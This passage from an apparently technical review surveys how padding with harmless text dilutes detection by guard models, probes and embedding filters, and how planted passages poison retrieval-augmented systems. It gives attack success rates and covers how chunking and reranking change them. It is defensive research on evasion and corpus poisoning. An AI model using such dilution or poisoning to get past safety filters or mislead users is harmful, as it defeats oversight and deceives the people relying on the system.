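Some newer general-purpose models detect harmful requests almost as well when the requests are surrounded by harmless text. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text around harmful requests. They tested five language-model judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3, as well as JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for preset questions instead of writing an answer. The judges let through between 0% and 5% of the requests they had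 blocked without the added text. The study did not run this test on its purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, because they cannot answer the test's set of questions.

Even the small losses may not be caused by the padding. When Li and colleagues sent identical inputs again, the language-model judges changed 5% to 9% of their decisions, while JEV changed only 1%. With padding, none of the requests JEV had blocked got through in one set, and up to 4% did in the other, where the sample was too small to rule out a true rate of zero.

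Li and colleagues consider the result inconclusive for another reason. They wanted to compare requests near JEV's threshold with requests far above it, but the supposedly borderline ones scored even higher than the others. Of the 79 requests that JEV blocked in the main set, only five were close to the threshold. A high score can fall a long way before the verdict changes, so the test shows that these judges withstand padding around obvious requests but provides almost no information about borderline ones.

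### Small classifiers and embedding filters

Embedding filters are much smaller than these judges, so the closest comparison is with small classifiers for prompt injection, which is text that gives an AI system unauthorized instructions, often from inside a document or web page. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the company ProtectAI. All three responded mainly to harmful wording, not to the presence of a planted instruction, so placing the instruction in a harmless document lowered the score or failed to raise it.

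The classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type, and on average gave the missed attacks a probability of 1% or less of being attacks. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of them. However, Biswas put the planted instruction at the end of each document and cut inputs off at 512 tokens. In any longer document, the classifier never received the instruction, so the miss would be due to truncation rather than dilution.

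Most earlier prompt-injection benchmarks use inputs of only tens to a few hundred tokens, according to *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), so they would not have revealed failures on long inputs. A model trained to resist injection had an attack success rate near zero on those benchmarks, but when it was given long synthetic papers to review, it followed the planted instruction in every one.

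No published experiment appears to have measured how the miss rate of a filter that compares text embeddings changes as harmless text is added around a harmful prompt. In the clearest demonstration of dilution, which concerns images, Rando and colleagues got an explicit picture past the Stable Diffusion filter by asking for a scene with many unrelated details. This shows that dilution can defeat a deployed embedding filter, but not how often it does.

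Research on text filters has mostly addressed questions other than dilution. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) trains classifiers on embeddings of harmless and malicious prompts, but deals mainly with instructions that the user types directly. It leaves instructions hidden in documents, where dilution matters most, to later work. Galinkin and Sablotny report error rates for jailbreak prompts and caution that only production use can show how their detector performs over time.

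The guard-model results don't measure how much detection embedding filters lose. A guard model can give a harmful passage more attention than its length would suggest, while mean pooling has no step that gives harmful content extra weight. This suggests that embedding filters lose more, but the size of their loss at a realistic operating point is unknown.

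## Does scoring a text in pieces solve the problem?

A filter can split a text into chunks and keep only the highest chunk score (max-pooling), so that harmless text in other chunks doesn't affect the harmful chunk's score. This stops most dilution, but a longer text gives the filter more chances to flag something harmless. The best published results come from rules that fall between averaging the chunk scores and taking the maximum.

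### Chunks and overlapping windows

In the toy example from earlier, harmful text has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference and harmless text has 0.1. Suppose one chunk is entirely harmful and the other n − 1 are harmless. The average of the chunk scores is

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{0.8 + 0.1(n-1)}{n}$$

which is 0.17 for ten chunks and 0.107 for a hundred. Max-pooling gives

$$S_{\text{max}} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_n) = 0.8$$

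for any n. An extra chunk can raise a maximum but never lower it.

Some dilution remains within chunks, because harmful text rarely fills a chunk exactly. For example, if a harmful passage of 256 tokens lies within one 512-token chunk, that chunk is half harmful and scores 0.61. If a chunk boundary splits the passage in the middle, two chunks are each a quarter harmful, and both score 0.34. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags the passage only in the first case.

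Overlapping windows fix the boundary problem. The filter scores windows of w tokens and starts a new one every s tokens, with s smaller than w. Any passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens lies entirely within at least one window. With 512-token windows starting every 256 tokens, that covers passages of up to 257 tokens. Overlap requires more computation, since a text of 10,240 tokens needs 39 windows instead of 20 separate chunks.

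A 50-token passage would still be only a tenth of its window, and in the toy example it would score 0.19. Chunking therefore limits dilution but doesn't remove it, because the harmful share now depends on the length of the window instead of the whole text. Shorter windows reduce dilution further, but they separate sentences that are harmful only when read together.

### Rules between the average and the maximum

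An activation probe can score every token, so it can pool on a much finer scale than a filter that embeds chunks. A maximum over single tokens is fragile, however, because one odd token is enough to flag a text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several alternatives. One of them averages the scores of T neighbouring tokens, moves along the text one token at a time, and keeps the highest average:

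$$S_{\text{rolling}} = \max_i \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

This is the maximum of rolling means. With a window of T = 10 tokens, a text with one token that scores 10 among zeros gets a score of 1, while a text with ten consecutive tokens that each score 5 gets a score of 5. A plain maximum over tokens would rank the first text higher.

Score-weighted pooling keeps every token but gives high-scoring ones more weight:

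$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, s_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At τ = 0 the weighted score is the plain average, and as τ grows it approaches the maximum. For the scores 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 1, and the weighted score at τ = 1 is 3.79.

An attention probe also computes a weighted average, but it learns the weights separately from the scores, so a token can get a large weight without having a high score. MultiMax, the Google DeepMind design, takes the highest token score for each learned component (or head) and adds these scores together.

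### Spam filters that split the message

The idea of scoring pieces predates modern language models. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, proposed it as an answer to the padding attacks that Lowd and Meek had measured. They treated an email as a bag of segments and called it spam if at least one segment was spam. If segment j has a probability p<sub>j</sub> of being spam, the probability for the whole email is

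$$P(\text{spam}) = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - p_j)$$

The product is the probability that every segment is legitimate. Training needed labels only for whole emails, because the method inferred which segments best explained those labels.

Jorgensen and colleagues split 36,674 emails by date into 11 sets, then trained a filter on each set and tested it on the next. In the test sets, they added up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail to half of the spam messages. For each test, they set the threshold so that 90% of flagged messages were spam and measured how much of the spam the filter caught.

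| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Segments by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Segments by position (two halves) | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression, no segments | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine, no segments | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes, no segments | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Naive Bayes caught no more than 50% of the spam. A filter could reach that rate while missing every padded message, because half of the spam had no added words.

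The most successful version sorted the words of each message, regardless of position, into three segments: words typical of spam, neutral words, and words typical of legitimate mail. The added words ended up in the legitimate segment and could not offset those in the spam segment. Cutting the message in half helped less, because a long block of added words took up much of both halves. When the researchers spread the same number of added words through the message, the two-halves version caught only 50.6% of the spam.

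Chunking for an embedding filter splits text by position, so it resembles the weaker version, but it fixes the length of the pieces instead of their number. A long block of harmless text therefore mostly fills its own chunks, where it can't affect the others.

In further tests, the same learning method without any splitting performed almost exactly like ordinary logistic regression, so the benefit came from the segments. When the researchers discarded the neutral and legitimate segments, added words had no effect at all, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. Harmless words carry information that a filter needs on ordinary mail, so a filter that ignores them completely resists padding but performs worse on ordinary mail.

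Jorgensen and colleagues found that retraining on padded spam also worked, but splitting needed no examples of the padding. Splitting did not withstand a spammer who knew all the training data and the words the filter used. In that test, the version that sorted words by type caught 74.3% of the spam, and the filters without segments caught less than 6%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all of them defeated for practical purposes.

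### Why long harmless texts cause false positives

Suppose a filter flags a harmless chunk with probability α and treats each chunk independently. A harmless text of n chunks gets through only if every chunk does, which has probability (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>. The false-positive rate for the whole text is therefore

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{text}} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

A rate of 0.1% per chunk seems low, but it grows quickly with length:

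| Chunks in the text | False-positive rate for the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To keep the false positive rate for a text of 100 chunks at 0.1%, the filter can flag only about one harmless chunk in 100,000. Even measuring such a rate is hard, since a million harmless chunks would produce only about ten false positives.

The spam formula has the same property. If an email had 100 segments, each with a 1% probability of being spam, the formula would give the whole email a probability of 63%, although no segment looks suspicious. Taking the highest segment probability instead would give 1%. Jorgensen and colleagues used only two or three segments per email, too few for this to matter.

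Chunks of the same text aren't independent, though, because they usually share a subject and a style. Whatever the dependence, the rate for the text lies between α and nα. Suppose 1% of harmless texts are computer security manuals, and the filter flags one chunk in ten in these manuals but never flags a chunk of anything else. If all texts are equally long, the average rate per chunk is again 0.1%. But the rate for texts of 100 chunks is now about 1% instead of 9.5%, because all the false positives fall on the manuals. The filter blocks practically every manual of that length. A developer who looked only at the average rate would miss this, and the errors would affect only the people who write or use such manuals.

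Overlapping windows add another kind of dependence, because neighbouring windows share half their text and so tend to produce false positives together. Going from 20 chunks to 39 windows should therefore raise the false-positive rate by less than the formula predicts.

### Setting the threshold by length

A developer can measure the effect of length without assuming that chunk scores are independent. The developer collects harmless texts of similar length, records the highest chunk score in each, and sets the threshold for that length so that only 0.1% of the texts exceed it. Repeating this for several lengths gives a threshold that rises with the number of chunks.

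Raising the threshold as the number of chunks grows loses some of the benefit of max-pooling, because it makes the test more lenient for padded texts. The size of the loss depends on how often harmless chunks get very high scores. For example, suppose harmless chunk scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Keeping the false-positive rate per text at 0.1% then requires a threshold of 0.41 for one chunk, 0.53 for 100 and 0.58 for 1,000.

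The harmful chunk in the toy example scores 0.8 and stays above all three thresholds. A chunk that scored 0.55 would be caught in a text of 100 chunks and missed in a text of 1,000. Padding still helps the attacker a little in this example, but much less than against an average. If real scores have more outliers than a bell curve, the threshold has to rise faster as the text gets longer, and the attacker gains more.

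### Probes on prompts of a million tokens

The best evidence on how these rules behave on very long texts comes from Kramár and colleagues. Their probes use the internal vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers made long test prompts by combining requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. All but one of the probes were trained only on short prompts.

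| Probe | Missed long attacks | Flagged long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The linear probe with a plain average missed almost every long attack. It missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so it could recognize most such requests when little other text surrounded them. The attention probe did almost as badly on long attacks, although it could in principle have learned to ignore the code. It may have given each harmless token only a tiny weight, but close to a million tiny weights can add up. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but their results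 show no false positives and most attacks missed.

The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every attack but also flagged more than four-fifths of the harmless prompts, which makes it useless as a filter. The false-positive formula suggests why taking the maximum over single tokens is risky at this length. If 900,000 tokens were independent, keeping the false-positive rate for the whole text at 1% would require a rate per token of about one in 90 million. Adding up the maxima of 20 heads may make this worse, since harmless text has 20 chances to produce a high score.

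However, a 20-head probe that used rolling means flagged only 1.0% of the harmless prompts, so the number of heads is not the whole explanation. Luck in training may also have contributed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data, and results varied much more from run to run for probes that used MultiMax pooling than for most other designs.

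The maximum of rolling means gave the best balance among the table's probes trained on short prompts. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so an isolated token has less influence. An automated search of about 2,500 designs also independently found variants of MultiMax. The best of these missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the harmless prompts.

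Small differences in the table mean little. The miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are all multiples of 1/231, so there were apparently 231 attacks, and the gap between 3.03% and 0.4% is six prompts. The rolling-means probe flagged ten of the 812 harmless prompts. That false-positive rate of 1.23% is high for a filter that blocks prompts on its own, but acceptable for one that passes suspicious prompts to a language model.

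Training on long prompts was an alternative to changing the pooling rule. An attention probe trained this way did about as well as the rolling-means probe, which was trained without long prompts. But its training cost 22 times as much, because the internal vectors of such long prompts don't fit into the memory of the chips used for training. The language models that Kramár and colleagues tested as judges also missed long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of them, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

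### Moving the threshold instead

This experiment may make the averaging probes look worse than they are, because the validation data used to set the thresholds contained no long prompts. A threshold that suits short texts can be wrong for long ones even if the scores still separate harmful from harmless. The 99.13% and 82.14% figures were each measured at a single threshold, and either might improve with a threshold chosen for that length.

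In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that adding harmless sentences after harmful prompts weakened a mean-pooled probe on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. At its original threshold, the probe still worked with two added sentences, but it flagged 81% of the prompts with four, 30% with six and 6% with eight.

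The harmful prompts' average score had fallen from 7.86 to −3.8, below the original threshold, but the harmless prompts in the comparison still scored far lower, at about −23.69. Bosco and Srinivasan moved the threshold to −18, where the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It then flagged every harmful prompt they tested, with up to 256 added sentences.

Bosco and Srinivasan's explanation matches the averaging formula. The average levelled off at the padding's score, which was near 0 here and well above −18. They acknowledge that padding with a much lower score could in principle push the average below the new threshold.

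Their explanation also suggests that the probe may be detecting the padding and not the harmful request. If the padding's own score is above the threshold, the probe should flag it even with no harmful request in front of it. The padding might score lower on its own, since Falcon-Mamba's running state carries traces of the harmful request into the sentences that follow. Bosco and Srinivasan don't report a false-positive rate for harmless prompts with the same padding, which would help show what the probe is detecting.

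Recalibration also depends on having harmless text that resembles what the filter will encounter. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that detects violations of written rules in 20 areas of regulation. They set its threshold to produce 5% false positives in one area and applied it in the others. The median false positive rate in the other areas was 7%, but it was about 26% or more in the worst 5% of cases. The ranking of the texts carried over much better than the threshold did, with an average AUROC of 0.943 in new areas and 0.952 in the original ones.

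### Is a harm-weighted score immune to padding?

Bosco and Srinivasan also replaced the average with score-weighted pooling, which they call a harm-weighted pool. The detector's score stayed at 57 as they added up to 256 sentences, far above the threshold of 6, which again gave 1% false positives. They describe the detector as "dilution-invariant by construction", regardless of how much padding is added or what it contains.

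The formula supports a weaker claim. Take one harmful token with score a and m padding tokens with a lower score b. The pooled score is

$$S = a - (a-b)\,\frac{m}{m + e^{\tau(a-b)}}$$

The fraction is zero without padding and approaches 1 as m grows, so each padding token lowers the score slightly. The score has fallen halfway from a to b when m equals e<sup>τ(a−b)</sup>. Whether that matters depends on τ and on the gap between the two scores:

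| Gap between scores | Halfway point at τ = 1 | Halfway point at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> tokens | about 89,000 tokens |
| 10 | about 22,000 tokens | about 7 tokens |

With a gap of 57 and τ = 1, no input could be long enough for padding to change the score meaningfully. With a gap of 10, the halfway point is well within the length of the million-token prompts that Kramár and colleagues used. The protection is therefore strongest for blatant requests, which have the largest gap, and weaker for borderline ones. McKenzie and colleagues set τ to 0.2 for their own score-weighted probe, although its scores may be on a different scale.

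Bosco and Srinivasan argue that their weighted average resists dilution better than a plain maximum, but the formulas imply the opposite for text added after the request. An extra token can slightly lower a weighted average but cannot lower a maximum. In their test with an optimized suffix, the two rules performed equally well.

Both rules also depend on the harmful tokens keeping their scores. When a model processes text from left to right, text after the request cannot change the vectors already computed for the harmful tokens, but text before the request can. Bosco and Srinivasan added text only after the request, so the harmful tokens' scores could not change in their test. The prompts with a million tokens of code are a harder test of this, because in some of them the request came last or near the end.

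The harm-weighted pool may also wrongly flag long harmless texts, a common problem with taking a maximum score. If τ is large enough to make padding irrelevant, the highest-scoring tokens decide the result, and a long harmless text has many chances to contain a high-scoring token. Bosco and Srinivasan set the threshold on harmless prompts without padding, and it is unknown how often the pool would flag long harmless documents. The false-positive rate can be high, as it was for the 20-head MultiMax probe.

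### What a maximum loses on ordinary text

Most inputs have no padding, and a defence against padding has to work on those too. Sadhu and colleagues compared pooling methods on texts of at most 512 tokens, each of which combined a rule with a description of a case. Using only the last token's vector gave an AUROC of 0.952, max-pooling gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. These differences are larger than they seem, because the same procedure scored about 0.71 with a random direction in place of the trained one.

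Taking the last token was the most accurate rule on clean text, but it was fragile. A single compliant-sounding sentence added to the end of the text made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught. A sentence with the opposite verdict at the beginning had almost no effect. A simple word-count classifier lost only 3.4% of its detections to the added ending. Lowd and Meek likewise found that the most accurate spam filter was not the most robust.

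McKenzie and colleagues ranked pooling rules differently. They trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, and tested six pooling rules on existing collections of conversations. Attention pooling, score-weighted pooling and the plain average did best, while probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly. These results can't be compared directly with Sadhu's because the tasks and models differed too much. Sadhu used a 1-billion-parameter model on short cases, while McKenzie and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model on conversations and medical notes.

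The maximum and the maximum of rolling means were less consistent in the McKenzie tests. The researchers' explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while a maximum reflects its most alarming moment. On one collection of conversations between doctors and patients, both rules came close to the best probes, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to judge the stakes. Scoring in pieces suits a filter that looks for an explicit harmful passage, which padding attacks usually involve. It is less suited to judgements that depend on how the parts of a text relate to one another.

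## How do adversarial passages get retrieved, and what does chunking do to them?

Scoring a text in pieces helps a filter because padding in one chunk can't lower the score of another. Retrieval systems also split documents, mainly because short passages are easier to search. An attacker who plants a passage in a document collection needs it to score high against users' queries, and splitting the passage can break up the text that produced that score. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three earlier attacks lost most of their effect once the system split documents and reranked the results.

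### Why one passage can match many queries

A retriever returns a fixed number of the passages most similar to the query, often five or twenty. A planted passage only has to score higher than the lowest-scoring passage that would otherwise be returned, whatever the absolute scores are.

Queries about the same subject have similar vectors, so a vector near the middle of such a group is fairly close to all of them. The formula that Gao and colleagues proved for sentences also applies to queries. If 100 query vectors have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, their average similarity to the middle of the group is 0.71. If the 100 queries cover many subjects and have an average similarity of 0.1 to one another, their average similarity to the middle is 0.33. If a passage needs a similarity of 0.6 to be retrieved, one in the middle of the first group would be retrieved for most of that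 group's queries, and one in the middle of the second group for few or none.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested nine retrievers. For queries about a single concept, such as a public figure, planted passages making up 0.0001% of the collection or less reached the top results for most queries. For a broad mix of queries, a single planted passage never reached the top ten, but with 100 passages, at least one did so for 5–20% of queries in most models.

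Hubness is the tendency of a few vectors to be near neighbours of very many others. Some harmless documents, such as glossaries and overviews, are natural hubs (*When Global Gating Is Enough*, 2026), so closeness to many queries doesn't prove an attack. Attackers can also plant hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites an experiment on searching images with text, in which one planted item ranked first for 84% of test queries.

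Ben-Tov and Sharif link a retriever's vulnerability to two properties, the first of which is how evenly its vectors spread out. If vectors with 768 numbers pointed evenly in all directions, two random texts would have a similarity close to zero. Many models have a much higher average, and Gao and colleagues measured about 0.8 for e5-large. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a model from the same E5 family consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, whose vectors are more evenly spread. They suggest that when queries occupy a narrower region, fewer passages can cover it. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and they left testing whether it is causal to later work.

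The other property is the similarity measure. Many retrievers use the dot product, which is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors:

$$q \cdot p = \|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

When a retriever scores passages by dot product, a long passage vector can outrank a better match. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, planted passages aimed at the retriever Contriever had a vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For a query vector of length 1, an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.8 would score 1.35, while a planted one with a cosine of only 0.2 would score 1.70. For Dragon+, a newer and much more robust retriever, the lengths were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for ordinary ones, so planted passages gain little from length. Cosine similarity removes this advantage because it ignores length.

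### The first experiments and their reproduction

Zhong, Huang and colleagues introduced this form of corpus poisoning in 2023, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They added adversarial passages to a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and searched it with test questions they had not used to create the planted passages. An attack succeeded if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. With up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the success rate was at least 50% for every single-vector retriever they tested, including supervised retrievers, which learn from labelled pairs of questions and passages. The basic version of Contriever, which learns without such labels, was far more vulnerable, with a single planted passage reaching the top 20 for 84.2% of questions.

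The 2025 reproduction ran the original code again and largely confirmed the results. The table gives success rates for 50 planted passages on Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia:

| Retriever | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web searches | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% |
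| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8% | 7.0% |

The results differ most for the fine-tuned Contriever. With one planted passage, the success rate was 0.5% in the original and 48.4% in the reproduction, whose suggested explanation is a typing error in the original. This comparison stopped at 50 passages, so it didn't retest the result for 500.

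The reproduction also tested attacks made without knowledge of users' queries. Adding adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of the collection gave success rates above 80% against both versions of Contriever on two small collections. One has 8,674 passages, so 0.01% is about one passage. The same attack had almost no effect on DPR and Dragon+. Contriever is therefore a poor stand-in for retrievers in general, although many poisoning studies use it.

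Both studies found that the passages work almost exclusively on the retriever they target. In the reproduction, most success rates on other retrievers were 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search method, and none of the planted passages reached its top 20. This suggests combining keyword and vector search as a defense. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding BM25 to vector search cut one type of attack's success rate from 38% to zero in 50 attempts. But attacks that targeted both kinds of search succeeded in 20–44% of attempts.

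Dilution can work against the attacker. In one of their 2023 experiments, Zhong and colleagues required each planted passage to begin with a fixed piece of misinformation. The attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The fixed message contributes to the passage's vector but is unrelated to most of the queries.

### From retrieval to a false answer

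A passage in the top 20 does no harm if the language model never receives it or ignores it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how often the system gave a false answer that the attacker had chosen. They planted five texts for each target question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and succeeded about 90% of the time. On Natural Questions the success rate was 97%, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever. Results were about the same with cosine similarity as with the dot product, so this attack doesn't depend on long vectors.

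For comparison, Zou and colleagues ran the 2023 attack on the same questions. The system retrieved the attack's passages almost every time but gave the false answer in only 1% of cases, because those passages are strings of nearly random words that make no claim. False statements written with no attempt to get them retrieved appeared in the results only about half the time, but they produced the false answer for 69% of questions.

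The 90% figure comes from a setting that favours the attacker. The system gave the language model the five most similar texts, and the attacker had planted five per question. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model had almost no genuine evidence. When the system retrieved more than five texts, the extra ones were genuine and the success rate fell.

### More competition from correct texts

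*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Some attacks try to make the system give a particular false answer. Others try to make it refuse to answer, either for chosen queries or whenever a query contains a trigger phrase. The benchmark uses five question-answering datasets, plus a medium and a large expansion of each that add more texts containing the correct answers.

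Most attacks worked well on the original datasets, but all of them became much less effective on the expanded ones. The table shows this for PoisonedRAG, in the version without access to the retriever, and for CorruptRAG-AK, the attack that held up best:

| Attack and dataset | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
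| CorruptRAG-AK, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

PoisonedRAG's 62% is already well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from using a different language model, since the one in the original tests is no longer available.

The expansions help because the added texts, which are close to the queries, push planted texts out of the top five and give the language model correct evidence to weigh against any that remain. For most queries in the original Natural Questions collection, the top five contained only one text with the correct answer. Retrieving more texts brought in mostly irrelevant ones, so it did little good there, unlike in the tests by Zou and colleagues. On the expanded datasets, retrieving more brought in more planted texts, but correct texts came in too, so most attacks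 didn't become more effective.

However, the benchmark added correct texts for questions known in advance. A real system's operator doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose, and the attacker can pick an obscure subject on which the collection has at most one good source.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences do not reliably protect these systems. Filters that look for unnatural wording or unusually long vectors had almost no effect, leaving PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions at 60% and 61%. Changing how the language model uses retrieved texts worked well against attacks that provoke refusals, but much less well against those that plant a false answer. The best defence, TrustRAG, combines a filter on retrieved passages with changes to how the model uses them. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, which is better than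 the overall conclusion suggests, but the system still answered only 68% of the questions correctly.

### What happens when the system splits and reranks documents

Many of these experiments treat each planted text as a single unit and give the retriever's top results straight to the language model. Nie and colleagues tested three published attacks in this simple setting, and then in a full system with chunking and a reranker. With GPT-4o answering questions from Natural Questions, the success rates were:

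| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking and reranking added |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |

The results were similar for five other language models and two other datasets, where no attack success rate in the full system was above 37%. GPT-4o also answered more questions correctly in the full system. With PoisonedRAG's texts in the collection, it answered 40.3% correctly, compared with 32.6% in the simple system. Without poisoning, it answered 45.1% correctly in the full system.

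In the simple system, the attack success rate of 88% and the rate of correct answers add up to about 121%. Unless the two figures come from different questions, at least a fifth of the answers contained both the correct answer and the attacker's, so some of the attacks counted as successful confused the system without completely misleading it.

A bigger limitation is that the full system added chunking and reranking together, so the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed. Nie and colleagues argue that rerankers favour passages that make sense on their own and answer the question. Reranking alone could therefore remove many planted texts. The low rates also apply only to attacks designed for simpler systems. An attack that Nie and colleagues built for systems with chunking and reranking kept its success rate near 90%.

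A test by Ben-Tov and Sharif suggests that chunking by itself doesn't always stop planted passages. They placed ten at random positions in the first *Harry Potter* book and loaded all seven books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, with its default chunking. Their description of the setup mentions no reranker. Chunking often joined a planted passage to ordinary text, but at least one planted passage still reached the top three results for 65% of questions about the main character. For 35% of the questions, the answer turned negative about him, as the attacker wanted. The test had only 20 questions and no version without chunking, so it doesn't measure how much chunking weakened the attack.

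### How much of the signal survives in a chunk

To isolate the effect of chunking on similarity, Nie and colleagues defined a signal retention rate. It divides the similarity between the query q and the best chunk c by the similarity between the query and the whole planted document D:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\max_c s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

The rate is the best chunk's similarity divided by the whole document's, so if the document has a similarity of 0.8 and its best chunk has 0.4, the rate is 0.5. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median rate was 0.319 for 100 documents planted by PoisonedRAG, and 0.297 and 0.343 for the other two attacks. Nie and colleagues estimate that a reranker reliably promotes a chunk only if the rate is about 0.70 or more. At this chunk size, every document from the three attacks fell below that.

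The averaging model from earlier shows how a whole document can match a query much better than its best part does. Suppose a document has four equal parts, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the query and zero to the other parts. The average of the four vectors has a length of only 0.5, because their differences partly cancel out. Their shared component in the direction of the query stays at 0.4, so the similarity of the whole document is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Splitting the document into its four parts leaves chunks with a similarity of 0.4 each.

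Chunking weakens a signal that is spread over a whole document. A harmful passage surrounded by padding has all of its signal in one place, so chunking strengthens that signal when the passage sits in a single chunk.

A low retention rate doesn't by itself mean that a planted document drops out of the results. The system splits genuine documents too, so the planted chunk only has to compete with their chunks. The rate also depends on the embedding model. In a model where even unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.8, the rate could hardly fall to 0.3.

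The effect of chunking also depends on the size of the planted documents. With chunks of 512 characters, the published figures imply a median rate of about 0.71 for PoisonedRAG. But in the original attack, the false statement in each text was only about 30 words long, and the whole text should usually fit in one chunk intact. Nie and colleagues therefore probably used longer documents, and their results may overstate how much chunking weakens the original attack.

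### Early and late chunking

The usual method, early chunking, splits a document and embeds each chunk separately, so the rest of the document has no influence on a chunk's vector. *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) proposes processing the whole document first, so that each token's vector reflects its context, and only then averaging the token vectors within each chunk.

Late chunking helps when a chunk makes little sense alone. Günther and colleagues give the example of an encyclopedia article on Berlin, in which one sentence refers to the city only as "its". That sentence's similarity to the word "Berlin" was 0.708 with early chunking and 0.825 with late chunking. For a sentence that named the city, the similarity was about 0.849 with both methods. With five-sentence chunks, late chunking raised average search quality from 52.4 to 54.3 out of 100 across three models and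 four search datasets.

The surrounding text can also weaken a planted signal. When Nie and colleagues tested their own attack with 128-character chunks, it succeeded roughly 80–86% of the time under early chunking and 70–77% under late chunking. They attribute the drop of about 10 points to dilution, because under late chunking each chunk's vector reflects the whole document. Unlike the comparison between the simple and full systems, this one changes only how the system computes the vectors. The reranker reads the same text in both cases, so the drop most likely comes from the retriever. With 512-character chunks, the difference nearly disappeared, with success rates around 90% under both methods. Nie and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the earlier attacks.

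The same averaging that hides harmful text from a filter can thus make a planted passage harder to retrieve. In a system that uses the same vectors for search and safety screening, late chunking might make planted passages slightly less likely to appear in search results, but it would also mix harmless text from the rest of a document into the vector of a harmful chunk. Before reusing search-index vectors in a filter, a developer should find out which kind of chunking produced them and measure how often the filter misses harmful passages in long, otherwise harmless documents.

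## Do guards on retrieved passages survive changes in length and wording?

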